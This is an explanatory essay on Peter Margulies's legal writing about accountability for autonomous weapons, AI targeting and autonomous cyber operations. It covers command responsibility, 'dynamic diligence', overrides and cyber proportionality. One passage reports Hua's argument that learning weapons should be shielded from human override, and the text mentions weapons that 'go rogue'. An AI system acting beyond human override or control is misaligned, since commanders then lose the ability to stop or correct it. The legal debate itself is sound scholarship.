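# Peter Margulies on accountability for autonomous weapons and AI in national security

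## Who is Peter Margulies, and what problem does he address?

Peter Margulies is a professor of law at Roger Williams University in Bristol, Rhode Island, who writes on national security, surveillance, immigration and the law of war. Since 2014, he has written about the use of software for decisions that, under the law, people have always been expected to make, such as whom to attack, how to answer an intrusion into a computer network, and whose messages to read. The best-known example is the autonomous weapon, which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Many critics want states to ban such weapons, but Margulies would let states use them provided they design, supervise and review them rigorously.

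Margulies came to the subject through legal services. According to his curriculum vitae at Roger Williams University School of Law, he earned his law degree at Columbia in 1981 and then spent three years representing psychiatric patients held under New York's commitment laws. He then taught in law school clinics, where students handle real cases under supervision, and from 1992 to 2000 he directed an immigration clinic he had founded at St. Thomas University in Miami. He joined Roger Williams as a visiting professor in July 2000 and became a permanent professor a year later. The school's own pages, including its profile *A Watchdog on Human Rights*, give his title as Professor of Law, while a biography at 911plus gives it as "Distinguished Research Professor of Law".

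After the September 11 attacks, Margulies began publishing on terrorism and the law. He also represented Afghan detainees at Guantánamo Bay, working with a colleague and outside litigators. His book *Law's Detour* (2010) is about justice under the George W. Bush administration. *National Security Law*, a casebook he wrote with Geoffrey Corn, Eric Talbot Jensen and Jimmy Gurulé, reached its second edition in 2019. He has also written commentary for the national security sites Lawfare and Just Security. He spoke to military audiences at West Point in 2017, on using AI to comply with the law of war, and at US Cyber Command in 2019.

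Five works carry his argument about machines:

- *The NSA in Global Perspective* (2014), on human rights and surveillance abroad by the US National Security Agency
- *Surveillance by Algorithm* (2016), on intelligence collection by computer
- *Making Autonomous Weapons Accountable* (2017), on the criminal liability of commanders
- *The Other Side of Autonomous Weapons* (2019), on AI as a means of complying with the law of war
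- *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold* (2020), on software that acts in computer networks without prior human approval of each step (his CV lists it as *Autonomous Weapons in the Cyber Domain*)

Across these writings, Margulies holds that existing law can govern these machines if states accept strict duties of care. He calls the duty for commanders "dynamic diligence", a standard of continuing care, and divides the duty for cyber operations into four precautions. He rejects both broad bans and unchecked use, and wrote in 2020 that commitment to a reasonable framework of review is "more productive than prescribing or prohibiting a particular technology". He openly acknowledges that his detailed rules for cyber operations go beyond *lex lata*, the law as it stands, into *lex ferenda*, the law as it ought to become, because existing law has not caught up.

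### The rules of attack

Margulies starts from the rules of international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict and is also called the law of war or *jus in bello*. Much of the law on attacks is in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. Suppose a commander learns that an enemy lorry loaded with rockets is parked beside a bakery in a busy town.

The rule of distinction allows the commander to direct an attack only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. The lorry is a military objective, but the baker and the people queueing for bread are civilians. If the baker starts passing rockets to the launch crew, he takes a direct part in hostilities and loses his protection while he does it.

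Even when the target is lawful, the rule of proportionality requires that the civilian harm the commander expects not be excessive in relation to the military advantage the commander anticipates. Applying the rule takes judgment because there is no formula for weighing military advantage against civilian lives. The test is what a commander could reasonably expect before the strike, so a bad outcome does not by itself prove a violation.

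An attacker must also take feasible precautions, which are practicable steps to avoid or reduce civilian harm, even if the attack would pass the proportionality test. If the commander can wait until the bakery shuts, use a smaller warhead or send a drone for a second look, and still destroy the rockets, the commander must do so. Margulies distinguishes practicable steps from those that are merely possible. An army may consider its resources, the limits of its technology, the need to save weapons for later battles and the disadvantage of revealing a new capability to the enemy. He adds that using a technology becomes more feasible as it gets cheaper and more common, so a sensor considered a luxury in one war may be legally required in the next.

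When software is involved in the commander's decision about the lorry, military lawyers classify the arrangement by the human's role. With a human *in* the loop, the machine can propose the lorry as a target, but nothing fires until a person authorises it. With a human *on* the loop, the machine can fire by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human *out of* the loop, nobody can step in. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) treats these as points along a spectrum. Davit Khachatryan places decision-support systems, which suggest or assess targets while a human formally decides, at the least autonomous end of a similar spectrum.

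The US Department of Defense counts a weapon as autonomous even if a human "on the loop" can override it. The US Navy has long used fixed autonomous weapons to stop missiles approaching its ships, and Margulies sees far less risk to civilians from these than from mobile offensive systems. The debate is mostly about mobile offensive systems. It sharpened in November 2012, when Human Rights Watch published a case against "killer robots" that Schmitt and Thurnher, in *Out of the Loop*, called a scathing critique. Human Rights Watch (2015) later argued that such weapons would create an accountability gap, because commanders would in most cases escape liability for what the weapons do.

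### Why machine judgment needs supervision

Margulies's case for legal duties rests on his account of how machine learning works, which he set out at length in 2020. Designers train a program on a large number of examples, called the training set. They then try it on separate data, the test set, and deploy it if it performs well enough. After it has been in use for some time, they review its performance and adjust the training.

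Margulies contrasts decision trees with neural networks. A decision tree lays out the factors in a choice in a diagram that anyone can read. In his example, friends decide whether to wait for a restaurant table, and the tree shows the day of the week, the weather, the time of their last meal and the comfort of the bar. A neural network passes data through many layers, each of which does part of the task. In face recognition, some layers distinguish faces from cars and trees, others find eyes and noses, and another flags particular people. Neural networks are often more accurate, but their outputs can be hard to visualise, since a graph of them might need ten or twenty axes and people can picture only three.

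Such systems are attractive because they can draw inferences in moments from data that would occupy people for months or years, and they can find patterns that people miss. When an intruder is inside a network, the damage may depend on a response within seconds, which Margulies calls "a job for machines, not humans". Requiring a person to approve every step would remove that advantage.

But he also describes several flaws, beginning with brittleness, which means that a trivial change in the input can produce a large and arbitrary change in the output. Computer scientists have made neural networks classify a stop sign as a yield sign by adding a few small white specks to the photograph. A person would ignore the specks and recognise the sign by its red colour and eight sides. A child can recognise a lion in an upside-down picture from its mane, teeth and tail, but a network may classify the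 rotated lion as something else. According to Margulies, this is because people learn from experience which features matter, while a network has only the data that its designers gave it.

Those examples date from 2020, and the systems have since changed a great deal. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified 8,573 failed first attempts by 24 newer models at intuitive visual tasks, and attributed 53% to perception and only 5% to abstract reasoning. Perception remains uneven. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), the best of six frontier models solved 10.6% of visual tasks on which people averaged 96.1%. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, a later model, ranked first outright in 11 of 21 perceptual abilities but trailed a rival on colour.

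In Margulies's most instructive case, a model made a dangerous error even though its data were correct. Designers had trained it to rank pneumonia patients by urgency, so that hospitals could first treat those likely to deteriorate fastest. The model rated patients who also had asthma as low risk, although asthma is itself a serious respiratory disease. Doctors knew the combination was dangerous and had admitted these patients straight to intensive care, where prompt treatment improved their outcomes. The model then linked asthma to good outcomes. A hospital that relied on the ranking would have moved asthmatics down the queue, depriving them of the prompt treatment that had produced those outcomes.

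Margulies discusses this case under brittleness, but it differs from the stop sign example, in which specks make a network's answer unstable. The pneumonia model's answer was steady, and the usual test would have counted it as right, because a test set from the same hospitals would contain the same promptly treated asthmatics with the same good outcomes. Researchers found the fault, he reports, only by sifting through the outputs and comparing them with the inputs. They could then correct the model with further data, but he thinks it difficult, if not impossible, to predict all such gaps in advance. A military model could have the same kind of fault. If it learned from past strikes on a road where few civilians died because pilots had always waited for the market to close, it might rate the road as safe to hit at noon. More testing of the ordinary kind would not reveal the error, so this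 kind of fault is a better argument for a duty of review than the stop sign is.

Margulies traces the next flaw, bias, to two sources. People who label the training data pass on their own prejudices, and machines can draw poor inferences from incomplete data. For example, a system for detecting terrorists might rely on facial hair because some men who commit terrorism in the name of Islam wear beards. It would miss other attackers, such as white nationalists, and flag a vast number of innocent men. In a hypothetical population where one man in a million is a terrorist and one in five has a beard, 199,999 of every 200,000 men flagged would be innocent, even if every terrorist were bearded. Margulies sees the same danger in network defence. Software trained on reports that focus on Iran may attribute to Iran an intrusion that came from China, Russia or a criminal gang, and then retaliate against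 the wrong party.

Such errors would be easier to catch if people could see how the machines reason, but the most accurate systems are the hardest to explain. A neural network's many variables make it accurate, but they also make it hard to explain a result briefly in words. Margulies describes one remedy, which is to change the inputs one at a time and see which changes alter the output. This helps an investigator, but it reveals far less than an officer could by explaining an order. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* treats inscrutable algorithms as one reason intent or negligence is so hard to prove after an unlawful attack.

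The last flaw is automation bias, the human tendency to trust a machine's output more than its reliability warrants. Margulies's main illustration is the crashes of the Boeing 737 Max, in which pilots seem to have struggled to go from relying on the software to flying the aircraft themselves. The example is imperfect, because elsewhere in the same article he traces the crashes to a system that acted on a single sensor, and he faults designers for paying too little attention to human habits and response times. Poor engineering therefore contributed at least as much as misplaced trust. He also describes a doctor who gives a computer's reading of a scan only a cursory check, believing the computer is virtually always right, which is closer to the work of approving targets.

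An officer who treats a targeting system as that doctor treats the scan is formally in the loop but adds little protection for anyone beside the lorry. This is a reason to impose duties in training before the decision and in review after it, as Margulies does. But he concedes that reviewers may also assume the machine was right and probe less deeply than they should, so the bias he wants review to correct can also weaken the review.

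## Can a commander answer for what an autonomous weapon does?

A duty to supervise and review a weapon has little effect unless someone can be held responsible for neglecting it. Suppose a commander sends an autonomous weapon to find lorries carrying rockets in a town, and it destroys a baker's delivery van and kills the people queueing beside it. A soldier who deliberately did the same would be guilty of a war crime. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) argued that when an autonomous weapon does it, prosecutors may be unable to convict anyone. The group wanted states to close this accountability gap by banning such weapons.

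The argument works by elimination. The weapon has no criminal intent, and international courts try only human beings. Trying a machine would also be pointless, since it can neither fear nor experience a penalty. Its programmers may not have intended or even foreseen the strike on the van. A commander who deliberately used the weapon to kill civilians would be criminally liable for doing so, but Human Rights Watch expected such cases to be rare. Victims could sue for negligence, but US law gives the armed forces and their contractors broad immunity for wartime conduct, and damages do not carry the condemnation of a criminal conviction. That leaves command responsibility, a superior's criminal liability for failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes that the superior knew or should have known about.

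### Where a machine strains the doctrine

Justice in Conflict traces the modern doctrine of command responsibility to the 1945 trial of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, whom a US military tribunal held liable for failing to prevent his troops' atrocities. Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, lists three elements: a superior–subordinate relationship, the superior's knowledge or culpable ignorance of the crime, and a failure to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress it. The subordinate must also have committed a crime, because the superior's liability derives from someone else's wrongdoing. The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, also requires the crime to result from the superior's failure to exercise proper control.

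Judges decide whether someone is a superior by looking for "effective control", the material ability to prevent or repress crimes. In the trial of the Congolese militia leader Jean-Pierre Bemba, the court listed ten signs of it, including the power to give orders, discipline troops and control finances. Spadaro thinks most of these signs apply only to human beings. Armies restrict, replace and withdraw all their weapons, including cruise missiles, without treating them as subordinates. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, argue instead that most of the signs apply to autonomous weapons, because a commander can instruct such a weapon, monitor it, limit its targets and withdraw it.

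Under the Rome Statute, a commander can be liable for negligently failing to find out about a crime, and need not know its details. This makes a commander's limited knowledge less of an obstacle than it seems in Human Rights Watch's objection that a commander would often lack the technical understanding to anticipate a particular unlawful act. Buchan and Tsagourias give the example of a weapon that mistook a civilian target for a military one in a training exercise. A commander who deployed it anyway should have known what might happen. The same is true of a commander who failed to install an available update that made the weapon better at telling the two apart. Buchan and Tsagourias accept that no reasonable commander could foresee every way a highly autonomous system might respond to new surroundings. A hidden fault like the one in the pneumonia model might therefore excuse the commander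 for the first bad strike, but hardly for continuing to use the weapon after several.

To prevent or repress crimes, a commander can test an autonomous weapon, restrict it or switch it off, unless it acts too fast or communications fail. Nobody can punish the weapon, and Spadaro argues that a superior lacks effective control over a subordinate they can never discipline or refer to prosecutors. Buchan and Tsagourias reply that repressing a crime includes restraining whatever is committing it, so repairing or withdrawing the weapon would count. Their answer seems better because the law requires only measures within the commander's power.

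The subordinate's crime is the hardest element to satisfy. Buchan and Tsagourias argue that a harmful, prohibited act is enough, even if whoever commits it is not to blame. If a mentally impaired soldier kills civilians, a court may excuse the soldier and still convict a commander who failed to intervene. Spadaro answers that such excuses are exceptional, whereas no machine can form a guilty mind. The human operator may lack one too, because they never meant to hit the van. Spadaro is right about the law as it stands, because an excuse matters only for the kind of being that can be guilty.

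### Dynamic diligence

In *Making Autonomous Weapons Accountable*, Margulies treats the weapon as the commander's subordinate and holds the commander to a standard of dynamic diligence. Hua (2020), in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, explains that under this standard the weapon must be able to request human review in riskier settings, such as a city with civilians in it, and people must be able to override it at any time. A weapon searching for rocket lorries in an empty desert might therefore attack without human review, but at the edge of a town it would refer its choice of target to an officer.

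Margulies does not require the officer to use the override. Hua writes that Margulies considers it an empirical question whether human input protects civilians or puts them at greater risk, because anger, fear and errors of reasoning distort people's judgment. The autonomous weapons system (AWS) must allow intervention, but IHL would not require anyone to intervene "if an AWS could do the job as well or better." Margulies also accepts that prior approval may not be feasible when the weapon must react faster than a person can.

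Margulies's proposal requires less than many advocates of meaningful human control want. Article 36, a campaigning organisation, coined that phrase in 2013, and it has no agreed definition. It usually includes predictable technology, accurate information about the target and its surroundings, the chance for a person to intervene in time, and someone to hold responsible. Some advocates treat it as a new principle of law, while others, including Hua, treat it as a guide to complying with existing rules. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, in a 2016 briefing paper for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, proposed that a person make a legal judgment about each attack, whereas Margulies would let some attacks go ahead without one.

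The override also helps keep the commander liable. Buchan and Tsagourias concede that a commander may lack effective control over a weapon that is very fast or operates where no message can reach it, and that command responsibility cannot arise if a weapon goes rogue. On its own, this limit would let commanders escape liability by giving up control. If the law requires them to keep a working override, however, they retain the material ability to prevent crimes, and deploying a weapon without one is itself a breach.

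Margulies's exemption for machines that perform "as well or better" is harder to apply because it requires measuring how well humans perform. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, points out that statistics on human targeting errors are lacking, and that a weapon's accuracy on one sample may not hold in a different battle. Armies would therefore have to collect data before they could apply the exemption. Shany (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, notes that the law of war permits attacks on legitimate targets but does not oblige anyone to make them, and that people can show restraint that the rules do not require. A machine that followed every rule better than a soldier might still kill people whom the soldier would have lawfully spared.

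### Can an override cost lives?

Hua thinks Margulies still insists on too much human control. She compares future weapons to AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the game Go by playing against itself and found strong moves that human players had overlooked. A weapon that learned in a similar way might choose a target that looks wrong to its supervisor, even though attacking it would spare more civilians. A supervisor with an override would probably stop the attack. In such a case, she argues, the duty to take constant care to spare civilians would require an army to shield the weapon from human control.

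Her example, as printed, supports the opposite conclusion. The weapon plans to strike target X, which would kill ten civilians, but the supervisor switches to target Y, which seems more lawful and kills fewer than ten. The switch therefore saves lives. She presumably meant that striking target Y would kill more than ten, which must be true for her argument to work.

With that correction, the objection is sound in principle, but its strength depends on error rates. Suppose, using invented figures, that a weapon makes 1,000 strikes, of which 20 are wrong. A supervisor stops 10 of the 20 but wrongly diverts 1% of the other 980, or about 10, to worse targets. If every error does equal harm, the errors prevented and the errors caused roughly cancel out. Wrongly diverting only 0.5% would mean about five fewer errors overall, and diverting 2% would mean about ten more. Supervision is less likely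 to help as the weapon becomes more accurate. If only 5 of the 1,000 strikes were wrong, a supervisor who caught all five but still wrongly diverted 1% of the rest would do more harm than good.

But this assumes that the supervisor can pick a new target. If the supervisor can only call off a strike, a mistaken intervention leaves the rockets intact. People may die later as a result, but the intervention kills nobody near target Y. An army could therefore meet Margulies's requirement and avoid much of Hua's problem by giving supervisors only a veto. Her comparison with Go also has a weakness. AlphaGo Zero could train on game after game with fixed rules and a definite winner, but after a real strike an army may never learn who was in the van.

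Hua prefers a test from Alan Schuller, who proposed in 2017 that a weapon is lawful if its users can reasonably predict that it will comply with IHL. No one then needs to approve or supervise its attacks, and programming alone may provide enough control. Users only need to predict behaviour that matters to the law, so they need not predict which route a drone will take over an empty field. Schuller thinks near-certainty is unattainable in war, but that a standard below reasonable predictability would encourage people to blame the computer. Hua would add a duty to make compliance as likely as feasible. She would also have armies test each weapon with different operators, because people may trust it too much or interfere when it is right.

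Schuller's test is easier to apply before an attack than Margulies's, but it would miss some of the faults that worry Margulies most. A weapon with a hidden fault like the pneumonia model's could pass Schuller's test on the day it is launched. The two standards work better together, with Schuller's applied to the decision to deploy and Margulies's to the commander's conduct from then on.

Miller (2021), in *Command Responsibility*, uses the doctrine as a model for defining meaningful human control. Before using a weapon, an army could ask whether the commander can know what it is likely to do and can stop it, which a court would otherwise ask about the commander afterwards. This avoids the problem of the machine's guilty mind, since nobody is on trial. It also gives "meaningful" some definite content. But it sets a condition for using the weapon and does not by itself settle who is guilty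 when something goes wrong.

### Command responsibility or negligence?

Spadaro classifies Margulies's chapter as a proposal for a new form of command responsibility, not an interpretation of the existing one. Courts already disagree about what the existing doctrine punishes. The Rome Statute makes commanders responsible "for" their subordinates' crimes, but the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in the Halilović case that commanders answer for their own failure to act, in proportion to the gravity of those crimes. Buchan and Tsagourias prefer the tribunal's approach, which makes it easier for them to argue that a commander can be responsible even if the machine is not guilty of a crime.

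Even the tribunal, however, was dealing with crimes that human subordinates had committed. Without such a crime, a commander could be punished only for supervising dangerous equipment carelessly, which is negligence. A state could reasonably make that an offence. But convicting an officer of a war crime against civilians for skipping a review would put that officer in the same category as people who kill civilians on purpose, and Spadaro doubts that such liability would be fair. Dynamic diligence makes more sense as a new offence of neglecting a duty, which legislatures would have to enact before anyone could be tried for it. Legal scholars are still proposing such changes. For example, Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, suggest adapting both command responsibility and the rules on accessories.

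James Kraska of the US Naval War College denies that there is an accountability gap. He argues, in an article whose abstract appears in International Law Reporter (2021), that a commander is always directly and individually accountable for every weapon used. But Spadaro notes that Kraska means a broad military accountability that includes administrative measures. A reprimand would count, but it would not answer Human Rights Watch's complaint that nobody would face conviction.

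Heller (2023) makes a stronger case that critics have exaggerated the gap. According to Bo, Heller argues that soldiers already kill civilians without committing a crime when a reliable missile malfunctions or when they sincerely mistake a car for a tank. On this argument, a gap created by autonomous weapons should worry us only if it is larger than the one we already accept, and Heller expects these weapons to misidentify fewer targets than people do.

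Bo replies that the comparison separates human and machine decisions, which war now combines. People choose the training data and set the target profiles, software suggests targets, and other people approve them, so several people may contribute to one mistake. Bo also argues that the existing gap in accountability is not inevitable. Calling a death a "mistake" can hide failures throughout the targeting process, in which each participant can blame another. Bo warns, too, against the opposite error of blaming whoever was closest to the event, as investigators of some air crashes did when they focused on pilots although automated systems had taken over much of the flying. When Bo wrote, no court had tried anyone for a war crime committed with an AI-enabled targeting system.

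Heller's point refutes the claim that every unpunished death from an autonomous weapon is a new kind of injustice. But his missile example assumes that the soldier did not suspect a malfunction. A commander who has seen test results showing 20 errors in 1,000 strikes expects errors, but does not know which strikes will go wrong. Expecting errors cannot be a crime in itself, because every army knows that some of its strikes will go wrong. The commander should be judged on whether they took reasonable steps to reduce the number of errors, which is the focus of Margulies's standard. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) reaches a similar position from military ethics. It warns that leaders may use confidence scores and procedures as "moral insulation", and recommends reasserting the responsibilities of human command without prohibiting military AI.

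### Human judgment in US policy

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and replaced on 25 January 2023, requires that autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the setting. A commander can exercise judgment by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to release a weapon, without approving each strike. The 2023 definition of an autonomous weapon, which Heller quotes, also includes weapons that nobody can override.

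Meaningful human control, as Roff and Moyes understand it, would require a person to consider each attack. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, argues that the department should adopt meaningful human control for AI in general, not just for the autonomous weapons that the directive governs.

Dynamic diligence falls between the two. The directive already requires something like the human review Margulies wants, since a weapon that cannot complete an attack within the time its commander intended must stop or seek further instructions. Margulies would also have the weapon refer to a person when civilians are nearby, and he would require an override on every autonomous weapon.

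The directive is departmental policy and does not create a war crime. But US service members who neglect their duties can already be punished under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice. If the department wrote the duties Margulies proposes into its orders, it could prosecute a commander who ignored them without treating the weapon as a subordinate. The penalties would be far lighter than those for a war crime.

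## Can fast-acting machines respect the limits on civilian harm?

Dynamic diligence is meant to limit the harm a machine might do. In *The Other Side of Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Margulies argued that AI can also help armies comply with IHL. The chapter appears in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Volume 2* under the heading of precautions. His argument affects that rule most, because an army must use a tool that spares civilians once it can feasibly do so. Margulies drew much the same conclusion in his 2020 article on cyber operations, where he argued that a state has a duty to use a more precise technology if it can feasibly do so and still respond effectively and in time.

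### AI in targeting

*Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, by the US research organisation CNA, gives examples of what such tools could do. A crew may fixate on the rocket lorry and miss a cyclist riding up to the bakery. CNA proposes software that monitors the area around a target and alerts the crew to new arrivals. It also proposes software that detects changes since planners estimated the civilian harm. If they made the estimate at night, when the bakery was shut, the software could flag the queue outside it in the morning.

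Both tools give a commander reasons to hold fire. But according to the ICRC's *Algorithms of War* (2023), advocates of decision-support systems usually say that they speed up decisions as well as improve awareness of the situation. Margulies's argument depends on better awareness, and an army can lose that gain by rushing its decisions.

In Gaza, Israel has used a system called Lavender to identify suspected militants. The magazine +972 reported in April 2024, from interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians and that about 10% of its identifications were wrong. It also reported that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike. At those rates, reviewing all 37,000 names would take about 206 hours, and about 3,700 would be errors. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described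 its systems as tools for analysts. A post for the Lieber Institute warns that facial recognition may also match a civilian to a known militant and feed the mistake into a targeting system.

Under Margulies's argument, whether the officers in these reports took adequate precautions depends on what else they could feasibly have done. If they had time for a proper check, a 20-second one would breach the rule of precautions however good the software was. A 10% error rate would also make a cursory check harder to excuse, because the officers knew that many of the names were wrong.

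The 2026 US campaign against Iran was faster still. EGIC's *A Remodelled War at Scale* reports that forces used AI to identify over 1,000 Iranian-linked targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. It also discusses a strike in Minab that hit a girls' school, Shajareh Tayyebeh, and reportedly killed more than 150 civilians. Investigations pointed to outdated intelligence and poorly maintained no-strike lists, which record the places that forces must not attack. This doesn't establish that software chose the school. But software that compared old records with recent images might have caught the mistake, which supports Margulies's claim that AI could protect civilians. However, an army can buy software to find targets faster without buying software to check them.

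Even accurate software may lead to more killing. A contributor to a Carnegie Endowment (2026) publication, who has worked with Shany on restraint in war, argues that the speed and scale of target generation threaten that restraint, but presents this as a theoretical argument, not an empirical finding. Assaad and Dorsey, in Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI*, think decision-support systems risk undermining distinction, precautions and proportionality, but accept that properly constrained AI could improve humanitarian outcomes. Their position is close to Margulies's, although they worry more about AI without those constraints.

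Some systems do more than supply information. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) observes that militaries are bringing AI into decisions about how to weigh expected civilian harm. Software can count the people in a street far more easily than it can judge how many civilian deaths would be justified to destroy a lorry of rockets. Eric Talbot Jensen, one of Margulies's casebook co-authors, is less concerned. In Liivoja and Väljataga's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (2021), he argues that the rules on precautions require an analysis but do not require a human to perform it, and that machines may one day do it as well or better. For now, the case for AI is much stronger for tools that help a commander identify who is present than for tools that recommend whether to fire.

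### Proportionality in cyberspace

Officers can often take a few more minutes to consider an air strike, but an intruder in a computer network can do great damage in seconds. In *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities*, Haataja quotes Australian defence scientists who hope that autonomous cyber agents will provide defences "at machine speed and scale". In his 2020 article, Margulies asks how such agents could act that fast and still keep their response proportionate. Cyber operations do not target people directly, so he worries less about distinction with cyber agents than with weapons, but an attack on a hospital or a traffic system can still injure civilians.

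What counts as proportionate depends on the setting:

| Setting | What the state is doing | What proportionality requires |
|---|---|---|
| Armed conflict | Attacking a military objective | Expected civilian harm must not be excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage |
| Self-defence | Using force to answer an armed attack | The force must be tailored to ending the attack and preventing more, and usually bears some relation to it in scale |
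| Countermeasures | Doing something otherwise unlawful to press another state to stop its own breach | The act must aim to restore compliance and must also be commensurate with the importance, scale and duration of the breach |

Countermeasures should normally be temporary and reversible, and they must stay below the level of an armed attack. A state may not use them against non-state groups such as criminal gangs. A countermeasure that does far more harm than the original breach is unlawful, even if nothing milder would have persuaded the other government to comply.

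Margulies illustrates the rules with three invented states. In one example, Ruritania launches an all-out cyber attack on Arcadia's power grid. Before using force in self-defence, Arcadia would normally check whether firewalls or milder measures could stop the attack, but the grid might be destroyed before it found out. Margulies would let Arcadia do this checking in peacetime, then set its agents to recognise an all-out attack and respond. He thinks this is compatible with *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 study in which international experts set out how existing law applies to cyber operations.

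In another case, Ruritania sends phishing emails to employees who maintain the control systems of an Arcadian power plant. The emails carry malware that could wreck the plant's machinery, but Arcadia has time to search the network and warn the staff. Immediate force would therefore be neither necessary nor proportionate.

If Ruritania did damage machinery at an Arcadian defence plant, Arcadia could attack the control systems of several Ruritanian defence plants, or cause a temporary power cut limited to the Ruritanian military. It could not set out to destroy the whole Ruritanian grid.

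Even a restrained response might harm Pacifica, which has attacked nobody. A missile aimed at Ruritania will usually stay out of Pacifica, but malware that disables servers in Ruritania also harms anyone in Pacifica who uses them. Arcadia has to count that harm too.

### The margin of appreciation

Connected networks make the effects of a response hard to predict, so a state forbidden to exceed the original attack at all would have to aim well below it. Margulies argues that this would reward whoever struck first. In *The Lawful Losers*, Eisenmann (2025) similarly argues that legal limits and the difficulty of attribution already hold democracies back in cyberspace. Margulies would give the victim state a margin of appreciation, an idea borrowed from the European Court of Human Rights. If Ruritania carried out a series of small, related attacks, Arcadia could add up their effects and respond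 with force that exceeds the total by a reasonable amount. Margulies acknowledges that some authorities would allow this only if the attacks were escalating.

His example of such a series is more phishing, this time against government agencies, with malware that could have caused physical damage if it had entered their networks. This is hard to reconcile with the power plant case. If a search and a warning to staff can defeat one batch of emails, they may defeat ten, and force would still be unnecessary. Arcadia should have to show that it needs to use force before the margin affects how much it may use.

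Margulies's main authority for the margin is a 1978 arbitration about airline routes. France had refused to let a US airline switch to a smaller plane in London on a service from San Francisco to Paris. The United States responded by threatening to bar Air France from flying its route between Paris and Los Angeles. The tribunal held that this was not "clearly disproportionate" and said that judging proportionality "can at best be accomplished by approximation". Margulies reasons that "approximation" only makes sense if a countermeasure may exceed the original breach, since a clearly smaller one would be lawful anyway.

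This reads too much into the case. A tribunal can forgive a state for a response that turns out to be excessive without allowing it to plan an excessive one. Blocking flights is also easy to reverse, whereas wrecked machinery may take months to replace.

Margulies sets limits on the margin. He thinks the United States would have gone too far if it had disrupted French police work or banking over a dispute about planes. In its 1997 judgment on Czechoslovakia's diversion of the Danube, the International Court of Justice stressed the continuing effects on the ecology of Hungary's side of the river. Margulies infers from this that countermeasures that take longer to reverse are more likely to be disproportionate. Flooding a website with traffic until it stops working would usually be proportionate, because the site recovers once the traffic stops. But flooding it for months might be disproportionate,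 as might an operation that foreseeably stopped people from selling shares as prices fell.

"A Moment in Time", a shorter version of the article in Liivoja and Väljataga's volume, adds an argument from criminal law. The Rome Statute makes an attack a war crime if the attacker knew that the civilian harm would be "clearly excessive", while Additional Protocol I prohibits harm that is merely "excessive". Margulies argues that the gap between the two standards leaves room for deference, and he wants similar room for countermeasures. But the Rome Statute determines when a court may convict a person. An attack can breach the Protocol without being a war crime, so the gap protects commanders from conviction but does not entitle states to do more harm.

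### Four precautions in return

To earn this deference, Arcadia would have to take four precautions: reconnaissance, coordination, repair and review. In armed conflict, the law already requires feasible precautions. For self-defence and countermeasures, Margulies says existing law treats precautions as evidence that a response was proportionate, and he proposes making them a duty in their own right. Under that duty, if Arcadia could achieve the same result with half the inconvenience to civilians, it would have to do so, even if the more disruptive option would otherwise be proportionate.

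Margulies finds support for his proposal in the US Department of Defense's law of war manual, which says that cyber operations should not cause civilians unnecessary inconvenience. Critics answer that this is US policy, not law. In *Necessity and Proportionality in the Cyber Context*, O'Meara (2025) thinks a treaty on cyber operations is unlikely soon, so the regulation of self-defence by cyber means depends largely on how states interpret existing rules. The duty Margulies proposes could become law that way, but only if enough states adopt his interpretation.

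**Reconnaissance** means mapping an adversary's networks before any attack. In Margulies's example, Arcadia has hidden malware in Pacifica's government networks. When Pacifica attacks, the malware detects the attack and strikes back on a similar scale. Without the malware, Arcadia might have blamed a third state, Ruritania. Margulies concludes that if Arcadia can feasibly plant such malware, it must, even if a spy has to carry it into Pacifica on a thumb drive. If Pacifica finds and removes the malware, Arcadia must plant a newer version where feasible.

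The 2020 article treats espionage on foreign territory as a legal duty, which few would expect even though most states spy. It justifies this espionage as a public good, because states that know each other's capabilities can respond more accurately. Margulies limits this justification to spying that only copies data, but the malware in his example can also attack. Pacifica could not safely assume that the malware would be used only after a Pacifican attack, so Pacifica might strike first to disable the malware. The 2021 version omits the passage that calls such espionage lawful but keeps the duty to carry it out.

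The duty would also favour powerful states. Arcadia could use a large intelligence service to qualify for the margin of appreciation, while a poorer victim without access to its attacker's networks would have trouble qualifying. Worse, if the poorer state used an agent without being reasonably certain of its precision, Margulies would let others infer that its response was disproportionate. A better version of the duty would require a state to study its own networks and whatever intelligence it can lawfully obtain, and would exclude malware that can attack.

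**Coordination** means using several systems to check one another. Pacifica might disguise a government network as a civilian one, or the reverse, by altering unused parts of its code. This might fool one agent, but Margulies thinks it would be much harder to fool several that use different methods. Suppose, with invented figures, that three agents each misidentify 5% of networks and Arcadia follows the majority. If their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong only about 0.7% of the time. But if all three learned from the same reports and make the same errors, the majority will still be wrong 5% of the time. Coordination therefore works only if the agents differ in their data as well as their methods.

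**Repair** applies after the response. If Arcadia's malware breaks software in Ritania while responding to an attack from Pacifica, Arcadia must supply a patch where feasible. An international body modelled on the Red Cross could pass patches between hostile states. Margulies would also count a prompt patch as reducing the harm for purposes of proportionality, but losses that people suffer before it arrives would still count. He admits that repair is the least practicable of the four and the furthest from existing law, and suggests that states might qualify for the margin by meeting only the other three.

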